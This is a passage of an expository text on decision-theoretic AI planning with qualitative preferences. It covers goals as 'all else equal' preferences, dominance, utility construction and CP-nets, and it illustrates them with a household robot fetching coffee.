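A third equivalent test matches the probability in one lottery with the probability in the other. The first lottery passes if they can be paired so that its outcome in every pair ranks at least as high. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) gives all three tests for collections of yes-or-no attributes like Harriet's. For the two routes, 0.5 of "both goals" in one pairs with 0.5 of "both goals" in the other, and each of the two middle outcomes pairs with itself up to the probability the routes share. The careful route's remaining 0.2 of "both goals" then pairs with the other route's remaining 0.1 of coffee with a broken vase and 0.1 of neither.

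A plan can make each goal more probable than another plan does and still be the worse choice. Suppose one plan has a 0.6 chance of achieving both coffee and an intact vase and a 0.4 chance of achieving neither. A second plan always achieves exactly one of them, with a 0.5 chance for each. The first plan makes each goal more probable, 0.6 against 0.5, but the second is certain to achieve one of them. If Harriet gets 10 points from either one and 11 from both, the first plan has an expected utility of 6.6 and the second has 10. Comparing plans goal by goal is reliable if the goals' values add up, but we can't tell whether they do from the goals alone.

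The residual makes it even harder for one plan to dominate another here than in a predictable world. The goals only compare outcomes that have the same residual, so all the outcomes with a given residual form an upper set, and so do all the remaining outcomes. A dominating plan must make both sets at least as probable as its rival does, so it must give every residual exactly the same probability as its rival. If one route has a 30 per cent chance of muddying the carpet and the other a 31 per cent chance, neither can dominate.

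### When dominance asks too much

Under the two-valued utility rule, a plan that was certain to produce coffee but spent the money and broke the vase ranked above a plan with a 99 per cent chance of achieving all three goals and a 1 per cent chance of achieving none. Most people would choose the second plan, but it doesn't dominate the first because it has only a 99 per cent chance of producing coffee. In *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, Müller and Wiesel (2026) describe the general problem that a gamble with any chance of falling below a fixed benchmark can never dominate it.

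They relax the definition by excluding utility functions that value some improvements vastly more than others. Applied to Harriet's three goals, their measure takes the best matching of the two lotteries and finds the expected number of goals that the first plan achieves and the second misses. This is the shortfall, here 0.01. On average the second plan achieves 2.97 goals and the first achieves 1, a gain of 1.97. The measure is

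γ* = shortfall / (gain + shortfall) = 0.01 / (1.97 + 0.01) = 1/198.

The second plan is then at least as good for every utility function in which the largest amount a goal can add is at most 198 times the smallest. If Harriet values coffee at 10 points, the vase at 4 and the money at 3, the largest value is little more than three times the smallest, so she should take the gamble.

Müller and Wiesel show that their relation is transitive, while some other measures of near-dominance are not. A planner that discards plans needs this property. Without it, the planner could discard X because of Y, then Y because of Z, and be left with Z even though Z doesn't beat X. But the relaxed test requires a limit on how unequal the goals can be in value, and a list of goals alone doesn't provide one.

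### Planning up to the trade-offs

Three years before the paper on goals, Wellman built SUDO-PLANNER, a program that used dominance in this way (*Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty*, 1988). It removes the plans that no reasonable preferences could support and leaves the choice among the remaining plans to another method.

Its main example is a patient with a bulge in the wall of the aorta, which may burst and kill him. Surgeons can repair it, but the arteries that supply his heart and brain are also diseased, so the operation could cause a heart attack or a stroke. SUDO-PLANNER represents these risks without probabilities, as a network of influences marked plus or minus. Repair makes a rupture less likely, and a rupture is bad, so this path from repair to the patient's welfare counts as a plus. Repair makes a heart attack more likely, so that path counts as a minus. A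 plus and a minus combine to give a question mark, so the program can't determine whether to operate.

The program can still determine something about how the decision should depend on other facts. Larger bulges are more likely to burst, so the case for repair grows with size. Any policy of operating on small bulges but not on large ones is therefore dominated by a policy of operating above some threshold size. This result rules out a whole class of plans, so the program doesn't have to evaluate them individually.

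Tests fit this scheme well. Wellman observes that it may be hard to decide whether to operate, but it is often obvious how a test result should affect the decision. For example, a result that makes surgery look more effective should never make the doctor less willing to operate. Harriet's errand is similar. Suppose Robbie loses nothing by looking behind the vase, and he might find a clear path to the free coffee. "Look, take the coffee if the path is clear, and otherwise do nothing" dominates plan B. "Look, take the coffee if the path is clear, and otherwise buy one" dominates plan A. He still can't choose between buying and doing nothing, but he should look first in either case.

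Other conflicts stop SUDO-PLANNER altogether. Severe heart disease makes the operation more dangerous, which is a reason against repair. It also shortens the patient's life expectancy, so he has less to lose from the operation's other risks, which is a reason for it. Wellman takes the first effect to be clearly larger in this case, but he can't express that with plus and minus signs. He let the program pass such questions to an outside source, which returns a sign so the analysis can continue. The medical example needed five of these answers, and he supplied them by hand. Five is a lot for one patient, but each answer is only a direction, which is easier to give than a full set of probabilities and utilities.

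Dominance would save more work if a planner could recognise it before constructing the plans it compares. In *Exact Dominance without Search in Decision Trees*, Jain and Loui follow Wellman and give conditions under which a program can cut off a branch of a decision tree this way, but they concede that the conditions "seem hard to meet".

### "Coffee and milk", "coffee or tea"

So far the list of goals has been fixed, but planners also create goals by joining two into one or splitting one into parts. Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 4 concerns which of these operations are valid.

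Suppose Harriet likes coffee with milk and dislikes it black:

| | Milk | No milk |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | −3 |
| No coffee | 0 | 0 |

Coffee gains her 10 points if there is milk and loses her 3 if there isn't, so it is not a goal. To test "coffee and milk", Wellman and Doyle use a framing that has this conjunction as an attribute, alongside "neither coffee nor milk" and "milk":

| Outcome | Coffee and milk | Neither | Milk |
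|---|---|---|---|
| coffee with milk | true | false | true |
| black coffee | false | false | false |
| milk alone | false | false | true |
| nothing | false | true | false |

Only coffee with milk and milk alone have the same values in the last two columns, so the test compares their scores, 10 and 0. "Coffee and milk" is therefore a goal, even though black coffee is worse than no coffee.

For "coffee or tea", the other attributes are "not both" and "tea". The only two outcomes that differ just in whether "coffee or tea" is true are coffee without tea and no drink at all. Suppose Harriet gets 10 points from coffee alone, 8 from tea alone, 7 from both and 0 from neither. "Coffee or tea" is then a goal, because coffee without tea scores 10 and no drink scores 0. Coffee is not a goal, because if she already has tea, adding coffee lowers her score from 8 to 7.

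Proposition 4 states the general pattern. If γ is a goal, then "γ and γ′" and "γ or γ′" are also goals in the framings just described, whatever γ′ is. The reverse inferences, from either compound to γ, are invalid.

The valid direction is weaker than it looks, because γ′ can be anything. If coffee is a goal, Proposition 4 makes "coffee and a broken vase" a goal in its own framing, which compares only coffee and no coffee, with the vase broken in both cases. This is true of Harriet's preferences, but a robot given the goal without the framing might break the vase. Wellman and Doyle warn that even when both parts are goals in an exact framing, the conjunction can fail to be a goal in some other framing.

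Doyle and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their logic, a desire for both things requires that having both be at least as good as every way of missing one or both, so "coffee and a broken vase" fails if Harriet prefers her coffee with the vase intact. They also prove that two desires with no atoms in common always combine into a desire for at least one of the two things. This proof for "or" doesn't need the restrictions on form that the proof for "and" requires.

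### Subgoals in a planner

Planners rely most on the splitting step. In AND/OR search, a program breaks a problem into smaller ones and records whether it has to solve all of them (AND) or any one of them (OR). "Coffee and milk" becomes two tasks, and "coffee or tea" becomes two alternatives.

Splitting "coffee and milk" into two tasks does no harm if both succeed, since Harriet gets the drink she wanted. But if Robbie makes the coffee first and then finds no milk, he takes her from 0 to −3, while fetching the milk first and then finding no coffee leaves her at 0. Milk is a goal in this example and coffee isn't, so Robbie should start with the milk if he isn't sure of finding both.

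With "coffee or tea", a search program can go wrong by continuing after it has made one drink. It behaves correctly if it marks the problem as solved once it has either drink, but if it adds both coffee and tea to its list of standing goals, it will go on to make the second drink and reduce Harriet's score to 7.

Doyle and Wellman still see a use for splitting goals. They compare it to looking for the "tallest smartest" people in a population by starting with the tallest and the smartest, who may not be the people wanted but are a reasonable place to start. But they want designers to acknowledge that an unjustified split may add an assumption that changes the preferences. Sometimes the assumption is easy to defend, as with the truck that needed both fuel and a load, since neither does any harm without the other. For coffee and milk, the planner can still use the two tasks to find a plan,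 then check whether the outcome of the whole plan, including what happens if the milk has run out, is better than doing nothing.

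## Adding trade-offs: from comparisons to a utility function

Robbie can use Harriet's three goals to reject one of his four plans, but not to choose among the other three. According to Wellman and Doyle, he would need to know the relative strength of competing goals, such as whether coffee matters more to Harriet than the money it costs. He would also need to know how the goals interact, such as whether she cares as much about coffee when her vase is broken.

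### Weights and interactions

The simplest addition is a weight for each goal, with no interactions. Let c equal 1 if there is coffee and 0 if there isn't, and let m and v do the same for the money being kept and the vase being intact. An *additive* utility function then has the form

u = k₁c + k₂m + k₃v.

Any function of this form with positive weights is consistent with all three goals. Going from no coffee to coffee while m and v stay the same always adds k₁, so coffee is a strict goal, and the same argument works for the money and the vase. This holds for positive weights of any size, so Robbie can't work out the weights from the goals.

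Their size does affect what he should do:

| Plan | Coffee 3, money 2, vase 10 | Coffee 1, money 2, vase 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: buy a coffee | **13** | 11 |
| B: do nothing | 12 | **12** |
| C: take the free coffee, breaking the vase | 5 | 3 |
| D: buy a coffee and break the vase | 3 | 1 |

The vase survives in both A and B, so its weight cancels out of that comparison. Buying is better exactly when coffee has a higher weight than the money.

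Many utility functions with interactions are also compatible with the goals. If we add 4cv to the first set of weights, coffee is worth 3 points when the vase is broken and 7 when it is intact, and all three goals still hold. If we subtract 5cv instead, coffee with an intact vase is worth 3 − 5 = −2 points, so coffee is no longer a goal. An interaction is compatible with the goals as long as achieving any one of them, while everything else stays the same, never lowers utility.

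Harriet can rank her eight outcomes without ties in 48 ways that make coffee, money and the intact vase all goals. Only 12 of these rankings can come from adding up weights. In each of the other 36, her preference between two of the three things reverses depending on whether she has the third. For example, she might prefer coffee to the money when the vase is broken, but the money to coffee when it is intact.

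### Why reaching a goal can lower expected utility

Suppose that Robbie's only route home from the café takes him past the vase. Buying is then certain to produce coffee and certain to use up the money, and it breaks the vase one time in five. With weights of 3, 2 and 10, its expected utility is

0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 3 = 11,

while doing nothing gives 12. Robbie would be sure to achieve Harriet's goal, and on average she would be worse off. Compared with doing nothing, she gains 3 points from the coffee, loses 2 with the money, and loses another 2 on average from the one-in-five risk to a vase worth 10.

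The loss comes from the side effects that Wellman and Doyle warned about. Coffee is still a goal, but Robbie can't buy it without spending the money and risking the vase. He should buy it only if the risk to the vase is below one in ten.

This calculation depends on more than the order of the scores. If we cube every score, the eight outcomes stay in the same order, but the choice reverses because the risky purchase now has an expected value of 0.8 × 2,197 + 0.2 × 27 = 1,763, and doing nothing has 1,728. Wellman and Doyle (1992) note in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* that utilities for uncertain plans can change only by a positive linear transformation, which multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant. The weights 3 and 10 therefore carry information about risk. They imply that Harriet would be indifferent between going without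 coffee for certain and taking a 30 per cent chance of losing the vase.

### Assembling utility from parts

Weights are easy to write down for three yes-or-no attributes, but Wellman and Doyle were considering a harder problem, planning large military transport operations. A planner might consider only cost and whether the cargo arrives when making a rough plan, but must also consider lateness, safety and the use of vehicles and crews when making a detailed one. Wellman and Doyle thought it impractical to write one utility function for all of this in advance, so they proposed storing *subutility functions*, each covering one attribute or a small group, and having the planner combine the ones relevant to each decision.

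A separate function for one attribute makes sense only if that attribute is utility independent of the rest. Suppose Harriet's coffee can be fresh, instant or absent, and she ranks gambles over these the same way whether or not the vase is intact. Her utilities in the two cases can then differ only by a positive linear transformation. If x is the coffee and y is the state of the vase, it follows that

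u(x, y) = g(y)u₁(x) + h(y), with g(y) > 0.

Here u₁ is the subutility function for coffee, g(y) is how much coffee matters when the vase is in state y, and h(y) is the part of the score that doesn't depend on coffee. Let u₁ be 0 for no coffee, 2 for instant and 3 for fresh. If g is 1 and h is 10 when the vase is intact, the scores are 10, 12 and 13. If g is ½ and h is 0 when the vase is broken, the scores are 0, 1 and 1.5. In both cases, the score for instant is two-thirds of the way from none to fresh, so Harriet would trade instant coffee for a gamble between fresh coffee and no coffee only if the chance of fresh were above two-thirds.

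With many attributes, the form of the whole function depends on how much independence there is:

- If each attribute, except perhaps one, is utility independent of all the others together, the function is *multilinear*. It can need a constant for every combination of attributes, or about a thousand constants for ten attributes.
- If every group of attributes is utility independent of the remaining ones, the function is *multiplicative*, which means a weighted sum or product of the parts. The number of constants then grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

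Nobody could check every group directly, but a theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968 reduces the work. If two overlapping groups are each independent of everything outside them, then so are the overlap, each group without the overlap, those two remainders taken together, and the union. (For some of these, the independence holds only in a slightly weaker sense.)

Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with an invented shipment. One supplied function covers expenses and lateness together, and another covers expenses, vehicles, facilities and crews. Because both groups include expenses, Gorman's theorem implies that expenses, lateness, and the group of vehicles, facilities and crews each have a subutility function. If preferences about lateness turn out to depend on expenses, the two supplied functions can't both be right. These subutility functions form a *utility tree*, in which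 small groups combine into larger ones by whichever form their independence allows. Any set of independence conditions determines a single tree.

This method specifies how to combine the parts, but not how to obtain them or handle parts that contradict each other. Wellman and Doyle also suggest that a planner might use the convenient forms even when the independence conditions fail, if the computation saved outweighs the resulting errors.

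### From statements to numbers

Harriet may not be able to supply subutility functions. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) shows how to construct a utility function automatically from comparisons like hers. A journal article with the same title followed in 2004.

The first step is to encode each statement as a pair of patterns. With the attributes in the order coffee, money, vase, we write 1 for yes, 0 for no and * for "anything, as long as it is the same on both sides". Harriet's coffee goal becomes

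1\*\* ≻ 0\*\*,

which stands for the four comparisons between coffee and no coffee. The goals for the money and the vase become \*1\* ≻ \*0\* and \*\*1 ≻ \*\*0. Suppose she also makes two statements about trade-offs: an intact vase over coffee, and coffee over the money. These become 0\*1 ≻ 1\*0 and 10\* ≻ 01\*. A more complicated statement may need several pairs of patterns.

The next step is to build a graph with a node for each outcome and, for every comparison, an arrow from the better outcome to the worse one. One outcome is preferred to another if a path leads from the first to the second. If a path leads back to where it started, the statements contradict each other, because an outcome would have to be better than itself.

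Finally, each outcome gets a number. McGeachie and Doyle give four ways to do this:

- the length of the longest path that starts at the outcome;
- the number of outcomes that can be reached from it;
- the length of the longest path in the whole graph, minus the length of the longest path that ends at the outcome;
- its position in a single line that puts every outcome above those its arrows lead to.

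All four give the better outcome the higher number in every comparison Harriet has made. By the first method, her outcomes get these numbers:

| Outcome | Three goals only | Goals and trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, money and vase | 3 | 6 |
| coffee and vase (plan A) | 2 | 5 |
| money and vase (plan B) | 2 | 4 |
| coffee and money (plan C) | 2 | 3 |
| vase only | 1 | 3 |
| coffee only (plan D) | 1 | 2 |
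| money only | 1 | 1 |
| none of them | 0 | 0 |

The two extra statements raise the number of ranked pairs from 19 to 27 out of 28 and settle the order of the four plans, although Harriet hasn't given any numbers. The only pair still unranked is the vase alone against coffee and money together. The first three methods give these two outcomes the same number, and the fourth arbitrarily puts one above the other.

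The methods can differ more on an outcome that appears in no comparison. In an example with seven outcomes, McGeachie and Doyle show that the first method gives such an outcome the lowest number, while the third gives it the joint highest. Both functions are consistent with every preference the person has stated.

### Keeping the graph small

The graph has 2ᴺ nodes for N yes-or-no attributes, which is more than a billion when N is thirty. A program can leave out nodes that have no arrows, but this doesn't always help, because a short list of statements can produce a very large graph. McGeachie and Doyle give a pattern in which four statements rank all sixteen outcomes of four attributes in a single order, and N statements do the same for 2ᴺ outcomes. That ranking has a simple formula, since each outcome can be read as a binary number, so they leave open how hard the general problem is.

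McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, use independence to break the graph into smaller ones. Decision analysts usually ask people which attributes are independent. McGeachie and Doyle's program starts by assuming that all of them are, then looks for pairs of rules that show otherwise. Harriet's preference about her raincoat reverses with the weather, so the program puts the raincoat and the rain in one group. Her dog's fleas stay in a group of their own. McGeachie and Doyle call this utility independence, but they test only preferences between outcomes that are certain, so it is closer to preferential independence.

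Each group then gets its own small graph and subutility function, and the program searches for positive weights for adding the functions together. Trade-offs make this harder. In Harriet's errand, coffee, money and the vase are three separate groups. The statement "an intact vase over coffee" ranks an outcome without coffee above one with it, which contradicts her coffee goal if the program compares only the coffee column.

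The program therefore has to decide which rules each subutility function follows. Every rule needs at least one function that follows it, and no function may follow rules that form a cycle. A general-purpose solver for true-or-false constraints finds an assignment that meets both conditions. For Harriet, the coffee function follows the coffee goal and "coffee over the money", and the vase function follows "an intact vase over coffee".

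The rules then become inequalities between the weights. Here the vase must have a higher weight than coffee, coffee a higher weight than the money, and the money a weight above zero. Weights of 3 for the vase, 2 for coffee and 1 for the money satisfy these conditions and reproduce the right-hand column of the table. Weights of 10, 3 and 2 also satisfy the conditions.

In his master's thesis, *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, McGeachie (2002) works through an example with 16 rules and nine attributes. The attributes fall into five groups, the largest with three members, so the five graphs have 22 nodes in total instead of the 512 in a single graph over all nine attributes.

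### Costs and limits

The saving depends on the groups staying small. If no group has more than about log₂ N attributes, McGeachie and Doyle estimate that the time and memory needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the worst case, all the attributes are in one group and there is no saving. The number of conflicts can also grow as fast as the factorial of the number of rules. McGeachie and Doyle expect this number to be manageable in practice, because people's stated preferences are not usually contradictory, but they offer no measurements.

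Sometimes no weights work, even for reasonable preferences. McGeachie gives an abstract example, which we can restate in terms of coffee. Harriet prefers fresh coffee to instant and instant to none. She would spend the money to get instant coffee instead of none, but not to get fresh coffee when she could have instant for free. Counting steps in the graph assigns 0 to no coffee, 1 to instant and 2 to fresh, so both improvements are worth the same. Her first choice requires one step to be worth more than the money, and her second requires it to be worth less. Values of 0, 3 and 4 for the coffee and 2 for the money would fit both choices, but the program fixes the steps before it looks for weights. It then has to merge the two groups or go back to the full graph.

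A more important limit for planning is that the numbers represent only a ranking. McGeachie explicitly leaves uncertain actions and expected utility out of his thesis. If Robbie used the numbers in the right-hand column to assess the purchase that breaks the vase one time in five, he would get 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, against 4 for doing nothing, so he would go ahead. Weights of 3, 2 and 10 are also consistent with everything Harriet has said, but with them he would do nothing.

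### How much to fill in

The case for a complete utility function is that Robbie has to act even when Harriet's preferences leave two plans unranked. He will then carry out one of them, perhaps because his search program found it first. Explicit weights at least let her see that he has valued her coffee at 3 and her money at 2, and correct him. Doyle (1994) grants in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities* that numerical utilities make it possible to compare all alternatives and use standard optimisation methods.

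But Doyle thinks a utility function may contain more information "than is really there". He adds that most people dislike putting numbers on their judgments but will often make qualitative comparisons with confidence, and he wants planners to use those comparisons even when there are too few to determine a utility function. Doyle and Wellman therefore treat the ranking as basic and derive any numbers from it. The tied outcomes in the table support this caution. Harriet never said that her vase was worth exactly as much as coffee and money together, but a robot that saw only the numbers would assume it was.

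In *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Doyle and Thomason (1999) describe a man called Aethelred who tells a planning expert, "I want to retire at age 60." The remark expresses only part of his mixture of preferences and beliefs, which includes worries about his health. A good adviser might work out what retiring at 60 would involve, but would also be willing to challenge the goal. A program that had already turned the remark into a complete utility function would have no reason to challenge it.

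I think the partial order is the better record of what someone has said, and that a planner can still calculate with it. If Robbie is willing to assume that Harriet's values can be added together, he can keep every set of weights that fits her statements, rather than pick one, and check whether they all rank the options the same way. All of them rank a safe purchase above doing nothing, so he can make that purchase without asking her. Their rankings differ for the risky purchase, which is worthwhile only if the coffee's weight exceeds the money's by more than a fifth of the vase's. He can then ask Harriet whether she would accept a one-in-five risk to her vase for a coffee at that price. Her answer will settle the choice without fixing any of the three weights.

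## Conditional preferences and CP-nets

Harriet takes milk in her coffee but not in her tea. Neither having milk nor going without it is a goal of hers, because her preference reverses with the drink, as her preference about the raincoat did with the weather. She can solve this by stating the condition with each preference, but a robot that serves her every day has to store many such statements and reason from them together. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) presents a data structure for this, called a *conditional preference network*, or CP-net.

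### Nodes, arrows and tables

A CP-net is a graph with one node for each attribute. An arrow from one attribute to another means that the value of the first can affect which value of the second the person prefers. The first attribute is called a *parent* of the second, and the second is called its *child*. Every node has a table with a row for each combination of its parents' values. Each row gives the person's order of preference among the node's own values for that combination, all else being equal.

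Harriet's drinks need two nodes, with an arrow from the drink to the milk:

| Attribute | Parent's value | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| drink | (no parent) | coffee over tea |
| milk | coffee | milk over no milk |
| milk | tea | no milk over milk |

If Harriet names the drink as the only parent of the milk, she is claiming *conditional preferential independence*. Once the drink is fixed, her ranking of milk and no milk must stay the same whatever happens to the money, the vase and everything else. In symbols, let u be the values of an attribute's parents, x and x′ two values of the attribute itself, and y and y′ any two settings of all the remaining attributes. Then

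(x, u, y) ≿ (x′, u, y) if and only if (x, u, y′) ≿ (x′, u, y′).

A ranking of all outcomes *satisfies* the net if it agrees with every row of every table, for every setting of the remaining attributes. One outcome *dominates* another if it is higher in every ranking that satisfies the net.

The tables usually contain strict preferences, so a CP-net is closer to von Wright's condition than to Wellman and Doyle's, which lets a goal make no difference in some circumstances. Boutilier and colleagues also consider tables with ties, but these can produce contradictions. Suppose Harriet didn't mind whether she had coffee or tea, all else being equal, and still wanted milk only in coffee. She would prefer coffee with milk to black coffee, and plain tea to tea with milk. She would also rank black coffee equal to plain tea, and tea with milk equal to coffee with milk. Coffee with milk would then have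 to be better than itself, so no ranking satisfies all these preferences. A tie between two values of a parent doesn't cause this problem if the preferences over the child's values are the same for both.

### Four drinks in order

In the net without ties, changing one attribute at a time gives a complete ranking:

1. Coffee with milk is better than black coffee, by the row for milk in coffee.
2. Black coffee is better than plain tea, by the row for the drink, since neither has milk.
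3. Plain tea is better than tea with milk, by the row for milk in tea.

Three rows therefore rank all six pairs of drinks. Boutilier and colleagues show the same pattern with a dinner of fish or vegetable soup and red or white wine, and find it somewhat surprising that so little information determines the whole order.

Now suppose Harriet likes drinks with milk in a mug and drinks without milk in a glass. The cup is a third attribute, with the milk as its parent. The net has five rows and eight outcomes, which it ranks as follows:

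| Position | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | coffee, milk, mug |
| 2 | coffee, milk, glass |
| 3 | coffee, no milk, glass |
| 4 or 5 | coffee, no milk, mug |
| 4 or 5 | tea, no milk, glass |
| 6 | tea, no milk, mug |
| 7 | tea, milk, mug |
| 8 | tea, milk, glass |

Only the two outcomes in the middle are unranked against each other, so the net ranks 27 of the 28 pairs. Harriet's separate goals of coffee, money and an intact vase ranked only 19, and the difference comes from the arrows.

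### Finding the best outcome

If the arrows never form a loop, the net is *acyclic*, and finding the best outcome is easy. Robbie sets the attributes without parents to their preferred values, then sets their children to the values preferred in that case, and so on down the net. For Harriet's drinks, he picks coffee, then milk, then a mug. The number of steps is proportional to the number of attributes.

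The same *forward sweep* works when circumstances have fixed some of the values. If there is only tea, Robbie starts from tea and then chooses no milk and a glass. This result is the best available because any other outcome with the same fixed values can be turned into it by going through the free attributes in order, parents first, and setting each to its preferred value. Each step either improves the outcome or leaves it unchanged.

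Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses the sweep to lay out a patient's medical record. The record in their example has two X-rays, a CT scan, a graph and two sets of notes. A doctor specifies how to display each item, depending on how the others are displayed. The options allow 432 layouts, but the program only has to set six values. It starts with the CT scan hidden, as the doctor prefers, and shows a processed version of the recent X-ray. If a reader opens one corner of the scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and runs the sweep again. It then shows the X-ray unprocessed and adds a summary of the recent notes.

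The sweep doesn't help with a constraint that rules out a combination of values. On Harriet's errand, the sweep selects the outcome with coffee, the money kept and the vase intact. If coffee has to be bought, that outcome is impossible, and Robbie has to compare the outcomes that remain.

### Comparing two outcomes

To compare two outcomes, Robbie looks for a sequence of *improving flips*. Each flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. If a sequence of flips leads from one outcome to another, the second dominates the first. In an acyclic net, the second dominates the first only if such a sequence exists. If there is none, some ranking that satisfies the net puts the first outcome above the second.

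The search can be longer than it looks. Coffee with milk in a glass and tea with milk in a mug differ only in the drink and the cup, but getting from the tea to the coffee takes four flips:

1. Take the milk out of the tea.
2. Move the plain tea from the mug to a glass.
3. Change the tea to black coffee.
4. Put the milk back.

Robbie has to remove the milk and later add it back because a glass is an improvement only without milk. If he changes the tea to coffee first, he reaches coffee with milk in a mug, which is the best outcome, so no improving flip leads away from it.

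When no attribute has more than one parent, a program can avoid such dead ends by working from the bottom of the net. It ignores any attribute that already has the right value and no longer affects anything below it. From the remaining attributes, it flips one that can be improved when no attribute below it can be. In the example, this rule produces the four flips above.

The rule can fail for an attribute with two parents. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They prefer a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't. A black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because changing to the black jacket and then to the white shirt is an improvement each time. But a program looking for this sequence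 can't complete it if it starts by changing the trousers to black, since changing them back to white is never an improvement. It has to return to the start and try the jacket.

### How hard the search can be

Computer scientists group problems into classes by difficulty. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem.

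The 2004 results cover acyclic nets with yes-or-no attributes and a fixed limit on the number of parents. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, supplied the last row:

| Shape of the net | Difficulty of testing dominance |
|---|---|
| tree (at most one parent each) | time proportional to the square of the number of attributes |
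| no loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | polynomial time |
| at most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| a polynomial number of such paths | NP-complete |
| any acyclic net | at least as hard as NP-complete problems; exact difficulty unknown |
| any net, cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

*Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that three parents per attribute are enough to make the third case hard, where the earlier proof needed six. It still lists the question about acyclic nets in general as open. That question is difficult to settle partly because the shortest sequence of flips can be exponentially long when the number of parents is unlimited.

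Goldsmith and colleagues proved the PSPACE result by turning planning problems into CP-nets. They used STRIPS, a standard planning language in which each action has preconditions and effects. A table row such as "milk over no milk, if coffee" works like an action that adds milk and has coffee as its precondition. Planning actions can change several things at once, while a flip changes only one, so the proof splits each action into single changes and adds an attribute that records which action is under way, so that no other action can start before it finishes. A plan then exists exactly when the goal state dominates the starting state. Deciding whether a plan exists was already known to be PSPACE-complete, so testing dominance must be at least as hard.

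Cycles also make it hard to tell whether a net is consistent. An acyclic net always is, because some ranking satisfies it. But suppose Harriet wants milk in coffee and none in tea, and also wants tea if there is milk and coffee if there isn't. She then prefers tea with milk to coffee with milk, plain tea to tea with milk, black coffee to plain tea, and coffee with milk to black coffee, so each of the four drinks is better than itself. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that detecting such contradictions is PSPACE-complete too. Gimenez and Mengin, in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization*, identify a class of cyclic nets in which a program can still find the best outcome in polynomial time.

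These are worst cases. A household robot's net might have few enough attributes to search directly, and there are also ways to shorten the search. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) gives each outcome a numerical rank and uses the ranks to cut off branches. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) splits a comparison into comparisons over smaller nets, and a single check is sometimes enough to answer "no".

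A café can list its drinks from best to worst for Harriet without proving that each drink dominates the next. It only has to avoid putting a drink above one that dominates it, which is easier. A program can order any two outcomes in an acyclic net without contradicting the net, in time proportional to the number of attributes. Plain tea in a glass and black coffee in a mug can go in either order. The resulting list is consistent with everything Harriet has said, but she might still disagree with it.

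### Parents outrank their children

Harriet never said whether getting her favourite drink matters more than having the milk right, but her CP-net implies that it does. It ranks black coffee, which goes against her preference about milk, above plain tea, which goes against her preference about the drink. In general, going against the preference for a parent variable counts as worse than going against the preference for a child variable.

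This priority comes from the words "all else being equal". "Coffee over tea" applies whenever both drinks have milk or neither does, so it ranks black coffee above plain tea, even though "no milk" is the right choice for tea and the wrong one for coffee. By contrast, Harriet wants the vase intact whether or not she gets coffee, so her goals don't rank coffee with a broken vase against no coffee with an intact one.

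The priority doesn't settle every comparison. Plain tea in a glass goes against one preference, about the drink, while black coffee in a mug goes against two, about the milk and the cup. The net doesn't rank them, because two failures lower down may or may not outweigh one at the top.

Someone who says "I prefer coffee to tea, and I take milk in my coffee" may well be comparing each drink the way she likes it. If the milk runs out, she might rather have tea. Her full ranking, from best to worst, would then be coffee with milk, plain tea, black coffee, tea with milk. Her choice of drink depends on whether there is milk, and whether she wants milk depends on the drink, so the arrows form a cycle. No acyclic net with these two attributes fits that ranking. Of the 24 ways to rank the four drinks without ties, 16 fit some acyclic net and 8 do not.

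Boutilier and colleagues struggled to think of natural preferences that form a cycle, because a cycle implies that its attributes are equally important, and they restricted most of their work to acyclic nets. Goldsmith and colleagues reply with the example of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also meat with red wine and fish with white. These preferences are consistent, but an acyclic net can't represent them. Harriet's second thoughts about black coffee have the same structure, which suggests that such cases are common wherever two things have to go together.

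A cyclic net can represent part of her ranking. It ranks coffee with milk and plain tea above black coffee and tea with milk, but doesn't rank the two drinks within each pair. To get the full order, Robbie can merge the drink and the milk into a single attribute with four values and store one ranked list. Boutilier and colleagues suggest this kind of merging, but note that it takes more space. Merging k yes-or-no attributes gives 2ᵏ values to rank, so if Robbie merged every attribute, Harriet would have to rank every outcome individually.

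### Adding importance

CP-nets have the opposite problem with attributes that don't affect each other. Harriet's coffee, money and vase form a net with three nodes and no arrows. This net ranks the same 19 pairs as her three goals, so Robbie can't use it to choose between buying a coffee and doing nothing. The problem gets worse with more attributes. Suppose a customer wants all ten optional features of a product, but every version in stock has exactly five. There could be 252 versions, and none would dominate another.

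*TCP-nets*, or trade-offs-enhanced CP-nets, add statements about which of two attributes matters more. *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2002) introduced them, and *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) gave a fuller account. If the vase is more important than coffee, an outcome with the vase intact is better than one with it broken, whatever happens to the coffee, provided that everything else is the same.

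For Harriet's errand, the statements "the vase matters more than coffee" and "coffee matters more than the money" settle the order of Robbie's four plans, as did the two trade-offs from which McGeachie and Doyle's method built a utility function. But each statement compares only two attributes, so together they still don't rank the intact vase alone against coffee and the money together. Importance can also be conditional. Harriet might put coffee above money when she has guests and money above coffee when she is alone.

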